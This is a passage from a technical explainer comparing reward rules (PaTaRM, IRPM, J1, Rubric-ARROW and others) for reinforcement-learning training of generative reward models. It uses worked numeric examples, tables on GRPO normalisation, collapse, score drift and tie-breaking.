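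Normalising the graded rewards within the chosen group gives advantages of about 0.69, 0.34, −1.71 and 0.69. The constant version gives 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 and 0.58. The two versions differ little while the group still contains a mistake, because the gap between 0 and 1.2 is much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1.4.

The constant and graded versions differ much more once every rollout ranks the pair correctly. Suppose the chosen scores improve to 8, 7, 7 and 8 while the rejected mean stays at 5.5. The constant version now gives all four the same reward, so the group contributes no learning signal. The graded version gives 1.4, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.4, and GRPO scales this small difference up to advantages of 1, −1, −1 and 1. This strongly pushes the model away from evaluations that rank the pair correctly but by less than two points. The push ends when all the margins exceed 2, since the graded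 reward has no higher step. Jian and colleagues set the step at 2 to match the filter for their warm-up pairs.

The rule also works when the model ranks the pair incorrectly. Suppose the annotator had preferred the other answer, so that the chosen scores are 6, 8, 4 and 4 and the rejected scores are 8, 7, 5 and 8. Only the 8 in the chosen group exceeds the rejected mean of 7, and only the 5 in the rejected group falls below the chosen mean of 5.5. Each is the only score in its group to earn a reward, so each gets an advantage of 1.73. Training can therefore start to reverse a wrong ranking if an occasional rollout scores on the correct side of the opposite mean, but the model learns nothing from the pair if none does.

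### Penalties for malformed output

Training requires a score that can be extracted from the model's output, so PaTaRM subtracts 0.5 from the reward if the tags around the parts of the evaluation are wrong and 1.0 if the score is invalid. IRPM, whose rewards are +1 and −1, subtracts 0.5 for any departure from the required format. *J1* tried a format reward for its pairwise judge and found no noticeable improvement.

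The size of the main reward matters only relative to these penalties. Without them, PaTaRM's constant of 1.3 would have no effect, because GRPO would divide it out. With a fixed penalty, the constant determines how much format counts relative to accuracy. In PaTaRM's constant version, the penalty for wrong tags is about 38% of the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong score. In IRPM, it is 25%. Under both formulas, a badly formatted evaluation with a score on the right side still gets a higher reward than a well-formatted one with a score on the wrong side.

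An implementer has to decide how to reward an output that contains no readable score. PaTaRM gives it −1.0, which is lower than the 0 for a wrong score. IRPM's formulas don't cover this case. If a program applied only the format penalty, the output's total reward would be −0.5, which is higher than the −1 for a wrong score, so the model could earn more by not giving a readable score on hard pairs.

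The rule also requires the trainer to have the scores for both answers at the same time, whereas ordinary training code shuffles all inputs and computes each reward separately. Jian and colleagues therefore wrote a sampler that shuffles whole pairs and always puts the two answers in the same batch, and a reward function that processes them together. Neither is necessary after training, when the model scores answers one at a time.

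### Deriving a family of rewards from Bradley–Terry

*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* classes the reward for a correct order as a heuristic. Maximising it makes the right order more frequent, but it does not fit a statistical model of how annotators choose. Song and colleagues instead start from such a model, the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over randomly drawn scores. They estimate it by comparing each of $G$ chosen rollouts with each of $G$ rejected ones:

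$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i,\,j}\sigma(s_i^c - s_j^r)$$

Four rollouts per answer give 16 comparisons, and for the example's scores $\hat{p}$ is 0.71. Using only the two mean scores would give a higher value, $\sigma(1.5) = 0.82$, because it ignores the spread of the scores.

The same sum can be split into one part for each rollout:

$$r_i^c = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma(s_i^c - s_j^r), \qquad r_j^r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sigma(s_i^c - s_j^r)$$

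The rewards in each group average exactly $\hat{p}$. Song and colleagues call this version IRPM-Preference. It is the soft version of the family because a narrow win gets a smaller reward than a wide one.

The split is more than a convenient way to share out the total. Write $e^c$ and $e^r$ for the complete evaluations, including their scores, and $\pi$ for the probability that the model writes them. The gradient of the preference probability $p$ with respect to the model's weights is then

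$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(s^c - s^r)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(e^c) + \nabla \log \pi(e^r)\big)\Big]$$

The term $\nabla \log \pi(e^c)$ is the change in the weights that makes the evaluation $e^c$ more likely. When we collect the terms for one chosen rollout, its change is multiplied by the average of $\sigma(s_i^c - s_j^r)$ over the rejected rollouts, which is the reward $r_i^c$. Basic reinforcement learning with these rewards therefore directly raises the Bradley–Terry probability, even though we can't differentiate through a written score.

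This procedure still differs slightly from the one that fits a scalar reward model, which maximises the logarithm of the probability. The gradient of $\log p$ is $\nabla p / p$, and dividing by $p$ gives a pair with a probability of 0.1 ten times the weight it would otherwise have, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong. Song and colleagues point out that maximising the logarithm of their estimate approaches the true maximum-likelihood solution as $G$ grows. However, their rewards are parts of the estimate itself, not its logarithm, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation reweights the pairs differently. The derivation shows where the rewards come from, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model fits the labels in the Bradley–Terry sense.

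The other four versions replace the soft comparison with simpler ones.

**Win rate (IRPM-AUC).** Each rollout earns the share of the opposite group that it beats:

$$r_i^c = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbb{1}[s_i^c > s_j^r]$$

These are the expected rewards under *J1*'s rule with random matching, so the win rate keeps the same goal and removes the randomness of the matching. The name refers to the area under the curve, a standard measure of how often a positive case outscores a negative one. That measure normally counts a tie as half a win, but Song and colleagues count it as zero, so the example's rewards average 11/16 instead of 12/16.

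**Mean, median and confidence interval.** These versions compare each rollout with one threshold that summarises the opposite group:

$$r_i^c = 2\cdot\mathbb{1}[s_i^c > \hat{\theta}_r + \delta] - 1, \qquad r_j^r = 2\cdot\mathbb{1}[s_j^r < \hat{\theta}_c - \delta] - 1$$

The reward is +1 if a rollout's score is on the right side of the threshold and −1 if it is on the wrong side. IRPM-Mean uses the group means as the thresholds $\hat{\theta}_c$ and $\hat{\theta}_r$. IRPM-Median uses the medians, which are less sensitive to a single extreme score. IRPM-Interval uses the ends of 95% confidence intervals, so a chosen rollout must score above the upper end of the rejected answer's interval, and a rejected rollout must score below the lower end of the chosen answer's interval.

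If the example had a margin $\delta$ of 1, the value for "much better" pairs, IRPM-Mean's thresholds would become 6.5 for chosen rollouts and 6 for rejected ones. The only change in reward would be for the rejected answer's score of 6, which would drop from +1 to −1 because it would no longer be strictly below the threshold. PaTaRM's graded reward also responds to margins, but it requires the same two-point gap however much the answers differ, whereas IRPM's margin comes from an annotator's statement about the pair.

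### The same eight scores under every rule

The table gives the rewards for the example, with a zero margin for IRPM and no format errors.

| Rule | Chosen scores 8, 7, 5, 8 | Rejected scores 6, 8, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| J1, matched in the order given | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| PaTaRM, graded | 1.4, 1.2, 0, 1.4 | 1.2, 0, 1.4, 1.4 |
| PaTaRM, constant | 1.3, 1.3, 0, 1.3 | 1.3, 0, 1.3, 1.3 |
| IRPM-Preference (soft) | 0.84, 0.73, 0.44, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.33, 0.91, 0.91 |
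| IRPM-AUC (win rate) | 0.75, 0.75, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.75, 0, 1, 1 |
| IRPM-Mean | +1, +1, −1, +1 | +1, −1, +1, +1 |
| IRPM-Median | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1, −1, +1, +1 |
| IRPM-Interval | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

What reaches the model are the advantages, here normalised separately for each answer:

| Rule | Chosen scores 8, 7, 5, 8 | Rejected scores 6, 8, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| J1, matched in the order given | 0.58, −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 | 0.58, −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 |
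| PaTaRM, graded | 0.69, 0.34, −1.71, 0.69 | 0.34, −1.71, 0.69, 0.69 |
| IRPM-Preference (soft) | 0.78, 0.10, −1.66, 0.78 | −0.09, −1.60, 0.84, 0.84 |
| IRPM-AUC (win rate) | 0.58, 0.58, −1.73, 0.58 | 0.15, −1.68, 0.76, 0.76 |
| IRPM-Mean; PaTaRM, constant | 0.58, 0.58, −1.73, 0.58 | 0.58, −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 |
| IRPM-Median | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.58, −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 |
| IRPM-Interval | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

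PaTaRM's constant reward gives 1.3 or 0 and IRPM-Mean gives +1 or −1, but they are the same rule once the rewards are normalised. Jiang and colleagues also use this rule, with rewards of 1 and 0, to train the scorer in Rubric-ARROW. The three systems therefore differ in their format penalties, margins, rubrics and data.

Most of the rules give similar results for the two mistakes but different results for the cases in between. For example, the rejected answer's 6 is below the chosen answer's mean of 7, so IRPM-Mean treats it as fully correct and makes it more likely. The soft version gives it a slightly negative advantage because a 6 counts less strongly against the answer than the two 4s do. IRPM-Interval treats it as a failure.

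The 5 passes the median test because of how Song and colleagues define the median. With four scores, two are in the middle, and their formula takes the lower one. The rejected scores in order are 4, 4, 6 and 8, so the threshold is 4 and the 5 passes. The usual median would be 5, and the 5 would fail. With an even number of rollouts, the formula makes the test easier for chosen rollouts and harder for rejected ones. Song and colleagues use four rollouts by default, so their results for the median may understate how well a symmetrical version could perform.

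IRPM-Interval's caution can make its rewards uninformative. With only four scores, the confidence interval for the rejected answer's mean runs from 2.45 to 8.55. No chosen score exceeds 8.55, so all four receive −1 and the group provides no training signal. Song and colleagues report that this version had a much lower average training reward than the others, and they attribute its weaker results to its sparse signal. On Qwen3-32B, IRPM-Mean had the best overall accuracy, and every version except the soft one improved on the untrained model. The soft version, which is the closest to the Bradley–Terry derivation, collapsed for reasons the next section explains.

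Whichever rule the trainer uses, if an evaluation has poor criteria but its score happens to earn a high reward, GRPO reinforces the criteria along with the score. *CE-RM* (2026) presents another pointwise generative reward model trained on pairs, but rewards the criteria and the evaluations separately. The model first writes criteria and then evaluates answers against them, and the training algorithm derives both rewards from the same preference label.

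### Which rollouts share a group

GRPO's group can hold the rollouts for one answer or for both answers in a pair. Song and colleagues normalise the rollouts for the chosen and rejected answers separately. Jiang and colleagues put all $2n$ rollouts for a pair into one group, where $n$ is the number per answer.

In the running example, the choice makes no difference for IRPM-Mean, because three of the four rollouts on each side are correct. It matters when one side has more correct rollouts than the other. Suppose the chosen scores are 8, 8, 7 and 7, and the rejected scores are 8, 8, 5 and 3. All four chosen rollouts are correct because their scores exceed the rejected mean of 6. Only two of the rejected rollouts are correct, because the two 8s exceed the chosen mean of 7.5.

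| | Chosen scores 8, 8, 7, 7 | Rejected scores 8, 8, 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |
| One group of eight | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 | −1.73, −1.73, 0.58, 0.58 |

With separate groups, the chosen answer has no effect on the update. With one shared group, all four of its evaluations become more likely, although their rewards are equal. Averaged over many samples, equal increases cancel out, because making some outputs more likely makes others less likely. With only four samples, they reinforce whichever evaluations the model happened to draw. A shared group therefore adds noise and may reduce the variety of the evaluations over time.

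A shared group also gives no signal on pairs where separate groups give none. If every chosen rollout beats the rejected mean, the chosen mean is higher than the rejected mean, so at least one rejected rollout scores below the chosen mean and succeeds. Because one side can't fully succeed while the other fully fails, separate groups give no signal only when every rollout for the pair earns the same reward, and then a shared group gives none either. Separate groups seem the cleaner choice because each answer is a separate input to the model, but neither team reports comparing the two approaches.

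### Why averaging the opposite side helps

Jiang and colleagues analyse the rule mathematically, treating each score as a fixed average plus random noise. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen answer's true average score minus the rejected answer's. Let $J_n$ be the probability that a random rollout's score falls on the correct side of the mean score of $n$ rollouts for the other answer (above it for the chosen answer, below it for the rejected one), with chosen and rejected rollouts weighted equally.

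Their first theorem is that $J_n$ is above one half exactly when $\Delta$ is positive, so a model that on average ranks the answers correctly gets more reward than one that gives them equal scores or ranks them wrongly. The proof assumes that the noise is independent between rollouts, continuous and symmetric around zero.

The second theorem measures the benefit of averaging, and it also assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution. If the scores for both answers have standard deviation $\sigma$ (here a measure of spread, not the function in the Bradley–Terry formula), the difference between one chosen score and one rejected score has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2$. Replacing the single rejected score with the mean of $n$ reduces the variance to $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. The probability of landing on the right side is therefore

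$$J_n = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1 + 1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. If the true gap equals the spread of the scores, so that $\Delta = \sigma$, this gives 0.76 for $n = 1$, 0.81 for $n = 4$, and 0.84 as $n$ grows without limit. The remaining errors come from the noise in the rollout that the trainer is judging, which averaging the other side can't remove.

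When the spreads $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ for the chosen and rejected answers differ, the formula has two parts:

$$J_n = \frac{\Phi(\Delta/a) + \Phi(\Delta/b)}{2}, \qquad a^2 = \sigma_+^2 + \frac{\sigma_-^2}{n}, \qquad b^2 = \frac{\sigma_+^2}{n} + \sigma_-^2$$

The example's scores have variances of 2 and 3.67 and a gap of 1.5. If those were the true values, $J_n$ would rise from 0.74 with single comparisons to 0.79 with means of four.

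The five-point gain in $J_n$ understates how much averaging helps training. GRPO learns from differences between the rewards in a group, so each reward should depend on the rollout's own score, not on luck. Suppose a chosen rollout should get no reward because it scores one standard deviation below the rejected answer's true average. It still gets one 16% of the time when compared with a single rejected score, but only 2% of the time when compared with the mean of four, because the mean has half the spread. Averaging helps mostly by removing these mistaken rewards, and the matching cases where a rollout should get a reward but doesn't.

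More rollouts take more computation, and the benefit levels off quickly. The table shows the formula alongside measured accuracy and training time. The accuracies, in per cent, are Song and colleagues' averages over RM-Bench and JudgeBench for Qwen3-8B. The training times, in hours, are from Jian and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model on 16 A100 GPUs.

| Rollouts per answer | $J_n$ if $\Delta = \sigma$ | IRPM accuracy | PaTaRM training time |
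|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.760 | | |
| 2 | 0.793 | 71.6 | |
| 4 | 0.814 | 74.0 | 4.4 hours |
| 8 | 0.827 | 73.7 | 8.8 hours |
| 16 | 0.834 | | 17.3 hours |
| No limit | 0.841 | | |

Going from two rollouts to four raised IRPM's accuracy by 2.4 points. Going to eight roughly doubled the training compute without improving accuracy further. This fits the theory, but a larger group also gives GRPO a more accurate average and is more likely to contain both successes and failures, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the steadier threshold.

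Some of the theorems' assumptions fail in practice. Written scores are not continuous, and a rollout can land exactly on the threshold, where it counts as wrong. Scores near the end of the scale also can't have symmetric noise, since an answer that averages 9.5 has little room to score higher. Strong asymmetry can make even the first theorem fail. Suppose the chosen answer scores 5 in 80% of its rollouts and 10 in the rest, while the rejected answer always scores 5.5. The chosen answer averages 6, so the gap $\Delta$ is positive, but most of its rollouts score below 5.5, and with four rollouts per answer $J_n$ is only about 0.40.

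Averaging also can't correct a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers. When the model prefers the wrong answer by one standard deviation, $J_n$ falls from 0.24 with one rollout to 0.19 with four. The reward then correctly marks most rollouts as failures, but the model has fewer successes to learn from. Whether the model recovers depends on which evaluations it can already write, since the reward can only select among them.

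### A parallel in image quality scoring

Researchers who train models to rate image quality arrived at a similar reward at about the same time as *J1*. *VisualQuality-R1* (2025) presents a model that looks at a single image, reasons in words and gives a quality score. Like the text models, it learns by reinforcement learning from comparisons between its scores. It uses the Thurstone model, a relative of Bradley–Terry that assumes normally distributed noise. *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026), which follows the same approach, computes the probability that image $i$ is better than image $j$ from the means $\bar{q}$ and variances $v$ of several sampled scores:

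$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar{q}_i - \bar{q}_j}{\sqrt{v_i + v_j}}\right)$$

*VisualQuality-R1* computes such a probability $p$ for each sampled score and compares it with the label $y$, which is 1 if image $i$ is better and 0 if it is worse. *MR-IQA* (2026), a later work on the same task, writes out the resulting fidelity reward:

$$r = \sqrt{p\,y} + \sqrt{(1-p)(1-y)}$$

For a preferred image this is $\sqrt{p}$. If we compute $p$ by comparing each score with the opposite side's mean and dividing by the combined spread, the four chosen rollouts in the text example get rewards of 0.92, 0.86, 0.65 and 0.92. Their advantages are 0.75, 0.18, −1.68 and 0.75, which are close to those from the soft Bradley–Terry reward.

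Because the Thurstone reward divides the gap by the spread, the model gains nothing by scaling up all its scores. If it doubled all eight scores in the example, ignoring the limits of the scale, the gap and the spread would both double and $p$ would stay the same, while the soft Bradley–Terry estimate would rise from 0.71 to 0.74 even though the model had learned nothing about the answers. The Thurstone reward encourages the model to give the same answer similar scores each time, since a smaller spread makes a correct preference more certain.

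The fidelity reward can also handle ties. According to *MR-IQA*, the official code for *VisualQuality-R1* reduces each comparison to a win, a loss or a tie. If a tie has the label $y = 0.5$, the reward is highest at $p = 0.5$, so the model learns to give equally good images similar scores. The text methods, PaTaRM and IRPM, can only drop tied pairs or force a winner.

The image models are weaker evidence that comparisons alone are enough, because their labels start as absolute ratings. Each training image has a mean opinion score, the average of many people's ratings, and the code turns two of these scores into a comparison. Ratings also allow any two images to be compared. *Multi-Granularity Reasoning for Image Quality Assessment via Attribute-Aware Reinforcement Learning to Rank* averages each score's reward over all the other images in the batch, which ties the scores of unrelated images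 to a common level. The text methods compare an answer only with another answer to the same prompt.

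## Keeping the training stable and the scores distinct

A reward can favor the right evaluations in a single update and still ruin the model over a few hundred updates. IRPM's soft reward did this by pushing scores further and further apart, and PaTaRM's constant reward apparently did it by letting them get too close together. Even stable training shifts the general level of the scores, and the finished model may still give two different answers the same score.

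### A reward that always favours a wider gap

Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with each of IRPM's five rewards, and only the soft reward made the model collapse. As a warning sign, the variance of the scores in each training batch kept rising with the soft reward. This variance stayed lowest with the mean and median rewards.

The soft reward averages $\sigma(s^c - s^r)$ over the opposing scores, and it keeps rising toward 1 as the gap widens. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1 in every rollout and the chosen answer scores 6, 6, 9 and 9. All four chosen rollouts rank the pair correctly, and their rewards are almost equal, at 0.9933 for the 6s and 0.9997 for the 9s. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the tiny standard deviation, which turns these rewards into advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1. Training therefore discourages the 6s as strongly as if they had ranked the pair incorrectly.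 IRPM-Mean gives all four rollouts the same reward, so the group has no effect on training.

Song and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop. The reward keeps rising as the gap widens, even after the order is right, and normalisation restores the push to full strength however small the remaining difference is. The scores therefore move towards the ends of the scale. A model that gives every decent answer a 10 can no longer rank those answers, which would explain the loss of accuracy.

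The remedy that worked was a reward that stops growing once the order is right. The win-rate reward stops growing later than the mean reward, and it had the second-highest variance. For example, if the rejected responses score 6, 8, 4 and 4, a chosen response that scores 7 earns the full reward under IRPM-Mean because it beats their mean of 5.5. Under the win-rate reward, it could still earn more by scoring above 8. Song and colleagues instead attribute the higher variance to individual opposing scores being noisier than their mean. Both this noise and the later stopping point may contribute.

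Another possible remedy is to keep the soft reward but not divide by the standard deviation. The 6s and 9s would then differ by only 0.006, and the push would weaken as the gap grew. The IRPM experiments changed only the reward, so they don't show whether this would have prevented the collapse.

Rising variance is an imperfect alarm, because a batch contains both chosen and rejected answers. If we ignore differences between prompts, its variance is

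$$\text{batch variance} = \text{average variance within an answer's rollouts} + \left(\frac{\text{gap}}{2}\right)^2$$

where the gap is the difference between the average chosen and rejected scores. PaTaRM's 8-billion-parameter model widened its average gap from 3.22 to 4.62 on benchmark pairs. That change alone would raise the variance by about 2.7, with no harm to the ranking. A developer can tell healthy learning from trouble more easily by plotting the two terms separately.

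### A reward that ignores the size of the gap

PaTaRM's constant reward gives 1.3 to any score on the right side of the opposite-side mean. With this reward, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy collapsed late in training. Jian and colleagues attribute the collapse to what they call margin decay. Because a narrow win gets the same reward as a clear one, the model can get the full reward through shortcuts, and the boundary between good and bad answers becomes fragile.

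Under this reward, the gap between two scores matters only relative to the noise in them. A model that always scores the chosen answer 5.2 and the rejected one 5.0 earns the full reward, and so does a model that always gives 8 and 4. However, an error of 0.3 on a new answer can reverse the first model's ranking but not the second's.

The two failures seem to need opposite fixes, since one reward varies too much with the gap and the other doesn't vary with it at all. The table shows the reward each rule gives a chosen rollout when all rejected rollouts have the same score.

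| Gap between the scores | Soft reward | Constant reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

PaTaRM's graded reward is higher when the gap between the two answers' scores exceeds two points, but it does not increase further for wider gaps. It therefore keeps the scores apart without driving them to the ends of the scale. Jian and colleagues found that it prevented the late collapse.

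IRPM's margin for "much better" pairs works similarly: it sets a minimum gap between the two scores and gives no extra reward for a wider one. In Song and colleagues' training curves, the margin reduced swings in the model's distance from its reference model and in the variety and length of its outputs. The average reward was slightly lower, as expected when the requirement is stricter.

However, the constant reward can't fully explain PaTaRM's collapse. After normalisation, it is the same rule as IRPM-Mean without a margin, and Qwen3-8B trained with that rule scored within 1.1 points of the version trained with the margin. Unusually large updates don't explain the collapse either, since PaTaRM's learning rate was a tenth of IRPM's.

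The difference may lie in the data. IRPM trains only on pairs with a strong human preference, whereas PaTaRM's difficulty filter keeps any pair that another model judged correctly in one to six of eight attempts, and some of the harder pairs probably have wrong labels. PaTaRM also writes new criteria for each answer, which gives the model more ways to produce a small, meaningless gap. Measuring the score gaps in the collapsed run would test the margin-decay explanation directly, but Jian and colleagues show only the run's accuracy. For a developer, a bounded step is a simple precaution, though a constant reward may be safe with clean pairs.

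### Normalising the two answers apart or together

GRPO's division can also magnify differences unrelated to the gap. IRPM normalises the rewards for the chosen and rejected answers separately, while Rubric-ARROW pools them. As the previous section explained, separate groups avoid the noise that arises when one answer's rollouts all succeed, but pooling has an advantage when the rewards include small penalties.

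Suppose seven of a pair's eight rollouts have scores on the right side. The eighth, for the rejected answer, has a score on the wrong side and earns −1. One of the seven, for the chosen answer, has a formatting error, so it earns 0.5 instead of 1 under IRPM's rules.

| | Formatting error | Wrong score | Each of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |
| Advantage, separate groups | −1.73 | −1.73 | 0.58 |
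| Advantage, one pooled group | −0.28 | −2.56 | 0.47 |

With separate groups, the formatting error counts as heavily as the wrong score because each is the only error in its group. Pooling the groups keeps the two errors in proportion. Rubric-ARROW's judge receives a reward of only 1 or 0, so it benefits little from pooling. IRPM has a format penalty but uses separate groups.

Neither arrangement helps when every rollout for a pair earns the same reward. *P^2O* (2026), which trains models on mathematical problems, addresses this by changing the prompt. On hard problems where every attempt had failed, adding a template to the prompt led 202 groups to produce at least one success and raised the average reward variance from 0 to 0.12. For a reward model, the equivalent would be a different scoring prompt or rubric for the pairs it always misjudges.

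### Group size and sampling temperature

Song and colleagues also varied the number of rollouts per answer and the sampling temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. They trained Qwen3-8B each time, with four rollouts and a temperature of 1.0 as the standard setting. The results are in per cent:

| Setting | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
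| Standard | 77.9 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| 2 rollouts | 76.7 | 66.5 | 71.6 |
| 8 rollouts | 77.5 | 69.8 | 73.7 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 76.0 | 68.1 | 72.1 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 77.0 | 68.0 | 72.5 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 77.8 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

Two rollouts are too few partly because they often agree. If each rollout independently has an 80% chance of success, a group of two contains both a success and a failure only 32% of the time. The figure is 59% for four rollouts and 83% for eight. By this measure, eight rollouts should have worked better than four, but they didn't.

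Temperature has a similar trade-off. A low temperature makes the evaluations of an answer resemble each other, leaving GRPO little to compare, while a high temperature makes the scores noisier. At 1.5, the average reward began below zero and then rose quickly. Since IRPM's rewards are +1 and −1, a negative average means failures and formatting penalties outweighed successes at first.

The evidence against low temperatures is stronger than the evidence for exactly 1.0. RM-Bench accuracy rises steadily from 0.3 to 1.0 and then levels off. The advantage of 1.0 over 1.5 comes almost entirely from JudgeBench, where the difference is about six of 350 pairs. Rubric-ARROW also uses a temperature of 1.0 in training, with six samples.

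### The same answers get new scores

None of these settings fixes the level of the scores. Jian and colleagues tracked the average scores that PaTaRM gave to the same RewardBench answers during training:

| Training step | 8B, chosen | 8B, rejected | 8B, gap | 14B, chosen | 14B, rejected | 14B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.77 | 4.54 | 3.22 | 7.91 | 4.38 | 3.53 |
| 32 | 7.09 | 3.56 | 3.54 | 7.76 | 4.07 | 3.68 |
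| 64 | 6.33 | 2.55 | 3.78 | 7.54 | 3.59 | 3.96 |
| 112 | 5.91 | 1.79 | 4.12 | 7.13 | 3.07 | 4.05 |
| 160 | 6.66 | 2.04 | 4.62 | 6.74 | 2.58 | 4.16 |

The PaTaRM paper presents these figures as evidence that the method does not widen the gap by pushing scores up without limit. That is correct, but the scores still moved a long way. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the midpoint between the average chosen and rejected scores fell by 1.8 points, while the gap between them grew by 1.4. Most of the movement therefore lowered both averages without separating them, even though the answers being scored were the same.

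The scores can shift together because the reward depends only on the differences between them. They may have shifted down because, at step 0, the chosen answers had little room to rise on a ten-point scale, while the rejected ones had plenty of room to fall. Reinforcing harsh evaluations of rejected answers probably made the model harsher towards all answers, since the same network evaluates both chosen and rejected ones.

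If a developer kept only answers scoring at least 6, the average chosen answer would pass at step 0, fail at step 112 and pass again at step 160. One precaution is to score a fixed set of reference answers with every new version of the reward model and use those scores to reset any threshold.

The low average for rejected answers, about 2, also leaves little of the scale for distinguishing poor answers from terrible ones. That distinction matters if the policy is weak and most of its answers are poor.

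### Ties and repeated scoring

IRPM's 32-billion-parameter model can give decimal scores from 0 to 10, yet Song and colleagues found that it gave both answers the same score in an average of 8.2% of benchmark pairs. To reduce these ties, they score each answer several times at a temperature of 1.0 and compare the averages. With two scores per answer, ties fell to 2.3% and average accuracy rose from 77.2% to 79.6%. With eight, ties fell to 0.47% and accuracy rose to 81.4%.

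Breaking ties explains only part of this improvement. A tie already counts as half correct here, so breaking one in the right direction adds only half a correct pair. The last column gives the most that breaking ties could have added with eight scores.

| Benchmark | Ties with 1, 2 and 8 scores (%) | Accuracy with 1, 2 and 8 scores (%) | Gain from 1 to 8 (points) | Most that breaking ties could add (points) |
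|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 5.1, 1.5, 0.28 | 79.6, 84.0, 84.8 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| JudgeBench | 9.0, 2.8, 0.3 | 74.6, 75.1, 77.7 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| RewardBench | 5.0, 1.2, 0.13 | 87.3, 89.3, 91.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| PPE, human votes | 11.3, 3.2, 0.89 | 64.3, 65.6, 66.1 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| PPE, correctness | 10.4, 2.6, 0.73 | 70.0, 74.5, 77.3 | 7.3 | 4.8 |

On RM-Bench, RewardBench and the correctness part of PPE, the gain exceeds this limit, so averaging must also have corrected pairs that the model had ranked the wrong way round. This is what averaging should do to random errors. If the true gap between two answers is $\Delta$ and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, comparing averages of $n$ scores gives the right order with probability

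$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

If the mean scores of two responses differ by half a standard deviation, the better response has a 64% chance of scoring higher when each is scored once, 69% when two scores are averaged and 84% when eight are. If the model consistently favors the worse response by the same amount, averaging eight scores lowers its accuracy from 36% to 16%.

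On the human votes, using eight scores removed nearly all the ties but added only 1.8 points. Even if that whole gain came from breaking ties, only about two in three would have been broken in the right direction. People often disagree about such answers, and a finer score can't resolve that disagreement.

Other pointwise models benefit from repetition too. Jian and colleagues report clear gains on RewardBench from averaging eight of PaTaRM's scores. Jiang and colleagues run Rubric-ARROW five times and take a majority vote, which raises its average accuracy from 73.1% to 75.6%. The same vote raises the accuracy of the version without reinforcement learning from 69.3% to 72.0%, so the training did not remove the benefit of repetition. A majority vote picks the better of two answers but doesn't score either, so policy training would still need averaged scores. Both averaging and voting take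 more compute with each repetition.

### Using the probability behind a verdict

Yes-or-no criteria produce far more ties than written scores do. With such verdicts, Rubric-ARROW's scorer tied on 140 of 488 cases from InfoBench, a test of instruction following, and on 115 of 444 from a similar test called IFBench. To get a finer score from one run, Jiang and colleagues look at the probabilities that the scorer assigned to the words "true" and "false" at the point where it writes its verdict on criterion $k$. They replace the yes-or-no value $a_k$ in the weighted average with

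$$d_k = p_k^{\text{true}} - p_k^{\text{false}}$$

which runs from −1 for a certain failure to 1 for a certain success.

Suppose a rubric has one hard rule, weighted 3, and one principle, weighted 1. Two answers satisfy both criteria, so with yes-or-no verdicts both score 1. Now suppose the scorer gives "true" a probability of 98% on the hard rule for both answers, but on the principle it gives 90% for the first answer and 60% for the second. If the remaining probability goes to "false", the values of $d_k$ are 0.96 and 0.80 for the first answer, and 0.96 and 0.20 for the second. The answers then score 0.92 and 0.77 instead of tying at 1.

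The finer score can also reverse the ranking that yes-or-no verdicts would give. An answer that barely passes the hard rule, at 55%, and clearly passes the principle, at 99%, scores 0.32. An answer that clearly passes the hard rule, at 99%, but clearly fails the principle, at 1%, scores 0.49. With yes-or-no verdicts, the first answer would score 1 and the second 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues compared their method with a control that used random probabilities:

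| Outcome | InfoBench, scorer's probabilities | InfoBench, random | IFBench, scorer's probabilities | IFBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ties ranked correctly | 98 of 140 | 63 of 140 | 68 of 115 | 67 of 115 |
| Correct rankings kept | 305 of 312 | 160 of 312 | 234 of 255 | 130 of 255 |
| Wrong rankings corrected | 5 of 36 | 12 of 36 | 13 of 74 | 38 of 74 |

On InfoBench the probabilities contain useful information, since they ranked 70% of the ties correctly. On IFBench they did no better on ties than the random control. The control's poor record on correct rankings is weaker evidence, because the control also scrambled pairs that weren't tied. Breaking only the ties at random would have been a fairer comparison.

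Breaking ties by coin toss gives the same expected accuracy as counting each tie as half correct. On that basis, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.6% on InfoBench but only from 70.4% to 70.9% on IFBench, where the method overturned 21 correct rankings and corrected 13 wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the scorer's confidence is meaningful, but their results support this only on InfoBench.

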